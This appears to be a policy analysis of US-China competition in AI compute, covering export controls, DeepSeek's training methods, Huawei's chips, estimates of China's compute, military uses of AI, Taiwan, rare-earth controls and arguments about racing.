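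Frequent changes to the controls have weakened them. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before one deadline and chipmaking tools before others, enough to last a year or more. Each reversal on the H20 and H200 also reminded them that Washington could cut off supplies at short notice, so they had reason to keep paying for Chinese alternatives even while they could buy American chips.

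## From chips to frontier models: DeepSeek and China's computing power

AI developers use compute to run experiments, train models and serve those models to people and programs. China has far less compute than the United States, yet its best models trail the best American ones by only months. DeepSeek, the company behind several of those models, shows how a developer can do so much with few chips and where the shortage still limits what it can do.

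### How long a training run takes

During training, a developer feeds trillions of tokens through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights. The work comes to roughly six operations for each weight the model uses, for every token. The length of the run is then

days = C / (N × p × u × 86,400)

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, p each chip's peak speed in operations per second and u the utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds.

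Training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s would take about 146 days if the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations per second. It would take about 386 days on 100,000 chips running at 30% of a 500 trillion peak, which is close to the 16-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950. All of these inputs are assumptions, and 8-bit training would shorten both runs. Finishing in 146 days would require about 264,000 of the slower chips, more than 80% of the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

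Cunningham (2026) writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model. Developers use the rest to compare designs and datasets, train small trial versions, and do post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once and drop the bad ones sooner. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that AI agents now do some of the research, so a company with more compute can also run more of these agents.

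Serving a model takes more compute as use grows, and agents working through long tasks generate far more tokens than chats do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls therefore affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A determined company can gather a few thousand good chips to train one model, but finding enough to serve millions of users is much harder.

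### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted them. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek also had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Hopper, many of them H20s.

DeepSeek used only 2,048 H800 chips to train V3, which it released in December 2024. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This figure made DeepSeek famous, but it leaves out staff, earlier experiments and most of the cost of owning a cluster.

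V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it therefore took about an eighteenth of the arithmetic needed for a model of the same size that uses all its weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C was about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The formula then implies that the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Because the H800's links are slow, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores to manage communication, so that data could move between chips while the other cores kept calculating. It also compressed the model's record of each conversation, which lets a chip serve more users with the same memory.

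DeepSeek made R1, released in January 2025, by training V3 further. It gave the model problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, had it write a group of solutions to each, and rewarded the solutions that scored above the group's average. Comparing solutions within a group removed the need for a second large model to judge them. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000. But R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run and offsets some of the savings from training.

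### What DeepSeek did with Huawei's chips

After R1's success, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on them and went back to Nvidia for training while keeping Ascend for serving. CANN's immaturity probably contributed to the failure.

Many Chinese developers divided the work in the same way. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. In DeepSeek's tests, the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance.

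In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that some of the training had been done on Huawei's chips. Neither DeepSeek nor Reuters specified which stage of training, which matters because the stages need different hardware. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, needs thousands of chips working in step. Much of post-training consists of generating and scoring answers, which separate groups of weaker chips can do well.

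V4's published weights contain better evidence. A model's weights start as random numbers, which a GPU splits among its cores to generate, so a chip with 148 cores produces a different pattern from one with 132. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of the starting values. Will DePue, writing for Unemployment Labs (2026), searched for these traces and concluded in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that DeepSeek had generated the starting weights for both versions of V4 on Blackwell chips. In all 24 cases where a developer had disclosed its hardware, DePue's result matched the disclosure.

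| Model | Developer | Date | Chips | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 (disclosed) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Nvidia B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Nvidia GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | Nvidia B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | Chinese accelerators | over 50,000 (disclosed) |
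| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Nvidia GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | Nvidia GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |

The Blackwell chip counts are rough estimates from the training-time formula, assuming 35% utilisation and runs of about two to three months. The full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The fingerprint identifies only the chip that generated the starting weights, so a company could in principle have done the training on other hardware. It also doesn't show where the chips were, so some of these developers may have rented them abroad, which was legal at the time.

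Huawei's chips seem able to handle most of DeepSeek's serving. According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, Liang said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips and considered them equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham estimates that these chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if most requests went to the smaller V4-Flash. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services was roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot.

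Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for serving, since Nvidia's GB300 produces about three times the output of an Ascend 950DT in Cunningham's model. In training, the GB300 does eight to ten times as much work as the 950DT. DeepSeek still wants Huawei's chips for its planned one-gigawatt site, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

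### Training on Chinese chips alone

Meituan, a food-delivery company, has gone furthest in training models on Chinese hardware. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Unemployment Labs found no sign in the weights that Nvidia chips were used. Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800. That rules out Huawei's newer products and suggests something like the Ascend 910B.

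LongCat uses about 48 billion weights per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so training took about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days, assuming 30% utilisation and subtracting time lost to failures. The model performs about as well in independent tests as small, cheap American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Meituan has shown that a company can complete a very large training run on Chinese chips, but not that it can reach the frontier with them.

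Other developers have disclosed little. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that Zhipu was the only notable lab whose training documents mention Ascend. The newest models from Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all show signs of Hopper use, so Zhipu has probably used Ascend for only some of its models.

To train a model as strong as Kimi K3 this way, a Chinese company would want 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's chips for most of a year, including the time for experiments. Moonshot hasn't published K3's training data, but if K3 was trained on as many tokens as LongCat, the run took a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to do that many, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s would take about five.

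### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI started from chip sales and divided them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, so China's 5% is roughly 1 million. The Chinese figure includes Huawei's chips and legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, but not smuggled chips, rented chips or chips from smaller Chinese makers.

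ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, attempts to count everything that Chinese companies can use.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
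| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's follow-up article gives the total as 2.7 million. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes from which chips each one includes. Without rented chips, smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers, ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.16 million. The two estimates aren't independent, though, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

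The follow-up article estimates compute from demand instead. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk calculated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running at all times. Corvino assumed that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, so these services need the equivalent of 431,000 H100s. Adding 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, which implies a total stock of 2.8 million.

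That match with the supply count is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Dividing the 558,000 chips by 10% instead would give 5.6 million, and dividing by 30% would give 1.9 million. The last step also seems to count some idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already include chips waiting for work. The number of chips running averages about 271,000 over the year, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

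Estimates of smuggling vary just as widely. *Epoch AI's Geopolitics of AI* lists a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If an H100 and its share of the server draw 1.4 kilowatts, that is over a million H100s, and newer chips would provide more compute for the same power. The paper also notes that the value of server imports China records from Taiwan is 75 times the value of server exports Taiwan records to China. This suggests that most of the servers travel through other countries, though some are ordinary servers that nobody needs to smuggle.

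Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the hardest to check. ByteDance had access to over 2,000 B200s in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). A Wall Street Journal report cited by Unemployment Labs describes about 36,000 Blackwells being installed for ByteDance in Malaysia. Together these are equivalent to about 95,000 H100s, less than a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate. US officials were still mapping such deals in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The November rule on remote access may now reduce much of this supply.

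China's official figures use a different measure. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the national total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops, or 788 billion billion operations per second, at 16-bit precision. That equals about 800,000 H100s.

A figure that Epoch AI published in October 2026 may be the most useful for comparing the two countries. Using customs records and domestic production, Epoch found that 72% of the AI compute made since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. Parrack uses a ratio of nine to one. Neither ratio would help much in judging a single company, because a developer can train only on the chips it controls.

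### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, and calculated how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so this gives an estimate of the power available to the servers. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers indicated which buildings were running.

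They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the buildings held, allowing four months between sale and installation. Three buildings appeared to hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, mainly because nobody outside Huawei knows what is in the racks.

Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about 14 times Horinger's compute, and about as much as Epoch AI estimates all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Horinger should grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI also finds that the compute of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site in early 2028 would have more than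 30 times Horinger's compute.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models lag the frontier by much less than these ratios might suggest. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind on a suite of benchmarks. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the technology analyst Dan Wang estimated in November 2026 that Chinese labs in general were six to nine months behind.

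Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, looks closer to the frontier. On one measure, the Progress Index, it reached the level of an American model 93 days after that model's release, but it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found it about equal to Anthropic's June model at cyberattacks on simulated computer networks. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

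A short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in cyber tests that July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Public comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so they probably understate the true lag.

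### Does efficiency make chips matter less?

DeepSeek published most of V3's design, so a company with more chips can use the same methods. If a technique cuts the cost of training to a fifth for everybody, a company with seven times as many chips can still do seven times as much training. When R1 appeared, however, many investors concluded that clever engineering could replace hardware, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

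Both sides are partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A developer with a seventh of the leader's chips, the same methods and the same growth will reach the leader's present level after

ln 7 / ln 12 ≈ 0.78 years

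or about nine months. Doubling the compute gap to 14 adds only another three months or so. The growth rates are assumptions, and national totals don't translate neatly into individual training runs, so the close match with the observed lag is partly luck. But it explains how a country can be far behind in chips and only months behind in models. The same sevenfold gap applies in full to the number of experiments a country can run and the number of agents it can put to work.

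The developers' choices are also evidence that chips have not become less important. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant all moved to Blackwell chips once they could get them. Some of DeepSeek's techniques are less useful to other companies. For example, DeepSeek gave up some processor cores to manage slow links between chips, which an American company with fast links has little need to do.

The lag is short partly because of efficiency and partly because Chinese developers can learn from what American models do and, in some cases, train on their outputs, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using distillation. A developer that relies on this method saves compute but needs another developer to reach the frontier first.

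Chinese companies can get around part of the shortage of computing power for serving models by publishing their weights. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American cloud companies then run the models for customers on Nvidia hardware. This spreads Chinese models without using Chinese chips, but most of the revenue may go to whoever runs the servers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That leaves them less to spend on the next model. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in one year.

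### Electricity

Of the inputs to AI, China has its clearest lead in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's construction of power infrastructure could help it narrow the gap in AI.

American companies can buy the chips but may struggle to get enough electricity to run them. A Blackwell chip and its share of a rack's other equipment draw about 1.9 kilowatts. At that rate, the 5.9 million AI chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 would need about 11 gigawatts, before cooling. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecasts that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2026, so the chips would need about a fifth of it. New power lines and plants take years to build. In PJM, the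 grid that serves Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, the price of reserving generating capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28. Some companies have installed their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

China has over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the same count, which is less than half of America's capacity but far more than a seventh of it. Much of this capacity houses ordinary servers, but chips are clearly scarcer in China than buildings or power. Cheap electricity also makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of capacity for each H100-equivalent, while a Blackwell rack needs about 0.8. Huawei's newer chips should waste less energy, since Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, and a third as much as the 910C.

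To match Colossus 2 with Horinger's mix of chips, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts, which China could probably supply. Huawei would also need nearly 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, but it had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

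## National security: military use, Taiwan and the value of a lead

Governments care about AI chips for security as well as commercial reasons. Armed forces and intelligence agencies run AI on them, and a war or an embargo could cut off the factories and minerals needed to make them. Some officials and AI companies also expect the country with the best models to gain an advantage that its rivals can't undo.

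### What armed forces run on AI chips

The best-documented military use is Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that helps the US military find and choose targets. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intelligence reports into one picture of the battlefield, marks possible targets and drafts plans. In a US Army demonstration several years ago, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that American forces used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran.

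Maven's use of language models peaked during that war at about 20 billion tokens in a day, roughly 45 times its earlier peak. That is about 231,000 tokens per second, which 25 to 121 chips, or less than two racks, could produce at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured on a Blackwell rack. The military needs more chips than that because demand comes in bursts, each classified network needs its own machines, and token counts leave out image recognition. But even ten times as many chips would fit in 17 racks. DeepSeek's paying customers use 150 to 500 times as many tokens a day as Maven did at its peak.

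Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in May 2026 that his biggest fear was that computing capacity might not keep up with demand. The work seems to need few chips, so the shortage is probably of secure data centres and approved software. The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users by September in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). One official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home replaced four hours of work on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

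Other military work needs large numbers of fast chips at once. *Don't Be Fooled, Advanced Chips Are Important for National Security* (Goodrich, 2025) lists modelling nuclear weapons, researching hypersonic missiles, analysing intelligence rapidly and defending against biological attack.

Most weapons, by contrast, run on old chips. The F-22 fighter reportedly carries an Intel processor from the 1980s, and many older jets and weapons use a 16-bit design that the US military adopted as its standard in 1980, according to Asia Business Daily's *Most Advanced Weapons Used 1980s Semiconductors*. Reliability matters more than speed in a missile, and changing the chip means retesting the whole system. The Pentagon often struggles to find anyone who still makes the old parts, according to ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*. China's growing share of the market for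 mature chips may therefore matter more to weapons production than its progress with Ascend AI chips.

### What the Chinese military buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers, which are the best public evidence of what it wants. McFaul and Bresnick describe several in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions.

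In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) traced 374 companies through more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. Buyers often used shell companies, and in some records, American chips were disguised inside "domestic" servers. PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 and A800, according to The Wire China. The count somewhat exaggerates evasion because it starts three years before the first broad controls and covers requests rather than deliveries.

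The confirmed quantities are small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes, some with hidden military ties, bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in six and a half months. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA wouldn't rely on American chips because it couldn't trust them. The requests show that some units were willing to rely on them, though many of the documents require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell how widely the PLA uses such chips.

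Export controls are unlikely to leave the PLA short of chips for its own use. If Maven's busiest day needed a few hundred chips, a smuggling trade that brings in more than 100,000 a year can supply a similar system. Bresnick (2026) concedes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that several applications, particularly those that recognise objects in images, don't need advanced chips at all. The controls probably affect the PLA more through the civilian models it adopts from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, because training those models takes far more compute than any one military unit needs. If a chip shortage sets a DeepSeek model back by six months, every PLA system built on it is set back by the same amount.

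### The cost of losing Taiwan's factories

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). China claims the island and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics considers a war or a full blockade unlikely for now, but thinks the risk is rising.

Its economists estimated the damage by assuming that industries that use chips would cut output in line with the fall in chip supply. In a blockade, production of phones and other advanced electronics would drop by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. They added losses from tariffs and falling financial markets. Vision of Humanity, the website of a peace research institute, gives a much lower estimate of the damage to the world economy. A confidential 2022 study by the US chip industry's association, described by Taiwan News, gives higher estimates for the United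 States and China.

| First-year loss of output | United States | China | Taiwan | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| US–China war (Bloomberg Economics) | 6.6% | 11% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Blockade (Vision of Humanity) | – | 7% | nearly 40% | 2.8% |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (industry study, 2022) | 11% | 16% | – | – |

The estimates differ by a factor of two or three, but those that cover both countries show a larger loss for China than for the United States. Bloomberg Economics may understate the American loss in a war, since it leaves out a Chinese minerals embargo and notes that a crash in AI shares could be worse than its model assumes. Chip stockpiles would run out within weeks. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that companies can't easily switch suppliers, because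 they have to alter and recertify their software for a different chip.

For AI, the loss would be much larger than these percentages suggest. A year without TSMC would stop nearly all of Nvidia's output. In 2026, that output provides more compute than all the AI chips the five largest suppliers had delivered by the start of the year. Huawei could keep making chips at SMIC. American companies would still have their existing chips, so a blockade would stop the American lead from growing long before erasing it. Chinese AI companies would also suffer, because about two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from foreign chips they bought, smuggled or rented.

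Some analysts expect Taiwan's chip factories to protect it, since both Washington and Beijing need them. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that joint investment in AI chips could strengthen this "silicon shield" by tying American interests more closely to Taiwan's. Two trends work against the shield. According to The Decoder, TSMC plans to have 30% of its most advanced capacity in the United States by the early 2030s, which would reduce the American stake in Taiwan. US export controls have also cut Chinese designers off from TSMC's best processes, so Beijing would lose less AI compute in a war than it would have in 2021, though it would still lose the ordinary chips its electronics and car industries need.

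### China's hold on minerals

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets in missiles and electric motors working at high temperatures. Gallium is used in radar and power chips, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. AI accelerators contain little of these materials, so China's leverage comes mainly from its ability to harm carmakers, arms manufacturers and makers of specialised chips.

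| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first clause | Dual-use goods for US military users | In force |
| 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials sold to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
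| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 measures claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, copying the method Washington uses to control Korean memory. Beijing suspended the measures for a year after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The truce never covered the April 2025 licences, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

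Bresnick argues that these controls frightened Washington into relaxing its own restrictions on AI chips. Events in November 2026 suggest the leverage has limits. BIS issued its rule on rented compute a week after Beijing extended the rare-earth truce. Eight days after the rule, China still extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade ministry institute, who called this "continued goodwill and flexibility". But two-month extensions give American buyers little security, and Beijing can respond to the BIS rule by letting them lapse in January.

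Mineral controls also become less effective once they are used. After China cut rare-earth exports in 2010, the foreign industries that used rare earths most became more innovative. Buyers can also stockpile a few hundred tonnes of gallium far more easily than they can stockpile processors. But a new refinery takes years to build, so the threat of mineral controls is strongest over the next few years.

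### Why a lead in frontier AI might last

Cyber operations are the most immediate example of an advantage from better models. A model that finds unknown software flaws lets its owner break into a rival's networks, or fix the flaws in its own before anyone else learns of them. The US National Security Agency has begun using Anthropic's Claude Mythos on classified networks, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). A lead of a few months can matter because an intruder who gets in early may keep that access after the rival catches up.

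Automated AI research is the main reason to expect a lasting lead. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that AI systems would eventually help build better ones, so a country with a temporary lead might be able to make it last. He used this as an argument for export controls.

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. Over the next nine months, it makes progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. The follower then reaches the same point and doubles its own speed. The leader is still nine months ahead, but the gap in ability at any moment is now twice as large. For the lag to grow beyond nine months, the follower must gain less from automation than the leader did. That is quite plausible when the follower has a seventh of the chips, because automated research needs compute both to run the AI and to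 carry out experiments. It would be less likely if the follower could steal the leader's model or train on its outputs.

### The case for holding a lead

One claim is that superiority deters adversaries. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who said that cutting the time between finding and striking a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) is more restrained, but also predicts that whoever controls the AI supply chain will have a significant advantage in future conflicts.

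Deterrence works only if the rival knows what it faces, and AI makes that difficult. A government can parade a missile, but if it demonstrates a way into the rival's networks, the rival will close it. AI also speeds up targeting, which leaves people less time to notice errors. On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a military base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence, though nobody has shown that Maven caused the mistake.

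A different argument is that a lead gives the leader time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could spend part of a comfortable lead on making advanced AI safe, which it couldn't do with a rival close behind. The growth rates used earlier to explain the lag between Chinese and American models give a rough price. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, a developer that moves half its chips from building better models to safety research falls back by

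ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.28 years

or a little over three months. A leader that is nine months ahead can afford that.

The American lead over China provides time for safety only if the leading American companies slow down together, which would take an agreement or a law. These companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so one that slows down alone loses its place to an American competitor within weeks or months, however far behind China is.

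*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using control of chips to get frontier AI rules adopted internationally. Countries would have to accept inspections of their frontier AI before they could import advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes. But the proposal depends on other countries wanting the chips. Beijing blocked or discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed them, so it may not accept inspections in exchange for chips. China will also need imported chips less each year as its own production grows.

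### The case against racing

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments are giving up safety rules for a lead they can't keep. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Vice President Vance's claim that too much regulation could kill the industry. In Abiri's view, each country removes safeguards because the other might, and both become more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody controls.

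As evidence that leads are short, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small gap on a general test can hide a large one on a dangerous skill. In July 2026, the best American models scored more than twice as high on cyber tests as Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The American lead in hardware has also lasted much longer than any one model's lead.

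The evidence is better that pressure to move fast weakens safeguards. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and moved its classified work to other companies' models. The two sides are now in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that depending on one supplier had been a mistake in any case. At a Senate hearing in May, he accepted that the policy on autonomous weapons needed updating. The administration was then asking to raise one autonomous-weapons budget from $225 million to $55 billion. The United States was ahead throughout, so a lead doesn't by itself make a government cautious. The Pentagon might have taken the same position without a Chinese rival.

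Abiri's argument is about deregulation, and a government could accept all of it and still restrict chip exports. The stronger objection to the export controls is that they may provoke China. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Chinese leaders might try to slow American progress, as Washington has tried to slow China's, if they came to believe the United States was close to a breakthrough. According to the same analysis, outsiders don't know whether Xi expects such a breakthrough soon.

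An attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop a breakthrough that was only months away, because the American companies would already have the chips they needed. It would hurt them more in a race expected to last five or ten years, but China would then have time to catch up by other means and would be risking a tenth of its economy. Sabotage of data centres, theft of model weights and a mineral embargo are cheaper and easier to deny or reverse. If China felt shut out, it might also rush, releasing or deploying systems with less testing.

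### How Chinese officials and scholars describe it

In official texts, the Chinese government presents the American controls as the source of the danger. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as attempts to disrupt the supply chain. Zhou describes China's mineral controls as a way to protect national security and prevent wider instability. BIS justifies its chip rules in very similar terms.

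*Drawing the Line* (2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai of the American military's use of AI, argues that buying from eight companies at once weakens each company's power to enforce its own limits, and that secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether human approval of a strike means anything. It finds too little public evidence to blame AI for the school strike, and recommends prior review, live records of what the AI advised and investigation afterwards. These proposals are sensible for any military. The PLA discloses even less about how it supervises the AI systems it is buying, and Chinese strategists want those systems partly because they distrust their own officers' judgment, according to Bresnick.

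### How the answer depends on timing

Export controls could reduce China's compute for some years but also push it to build an industry that later makes more chips than it would have without them. Whether this would benefit the United States depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to decide a contest between countries.

Let p be the chance that this happens while the controls still bind. Say that until then the controls divide China's compute by a, and that afterwards China has b times as much as it would have had without them. Each doubling of compute is worth about the same number of months, so it makes sense to compare the two effects as logarithms. The controls break even when

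p × ln a = (1 − p) × ln b

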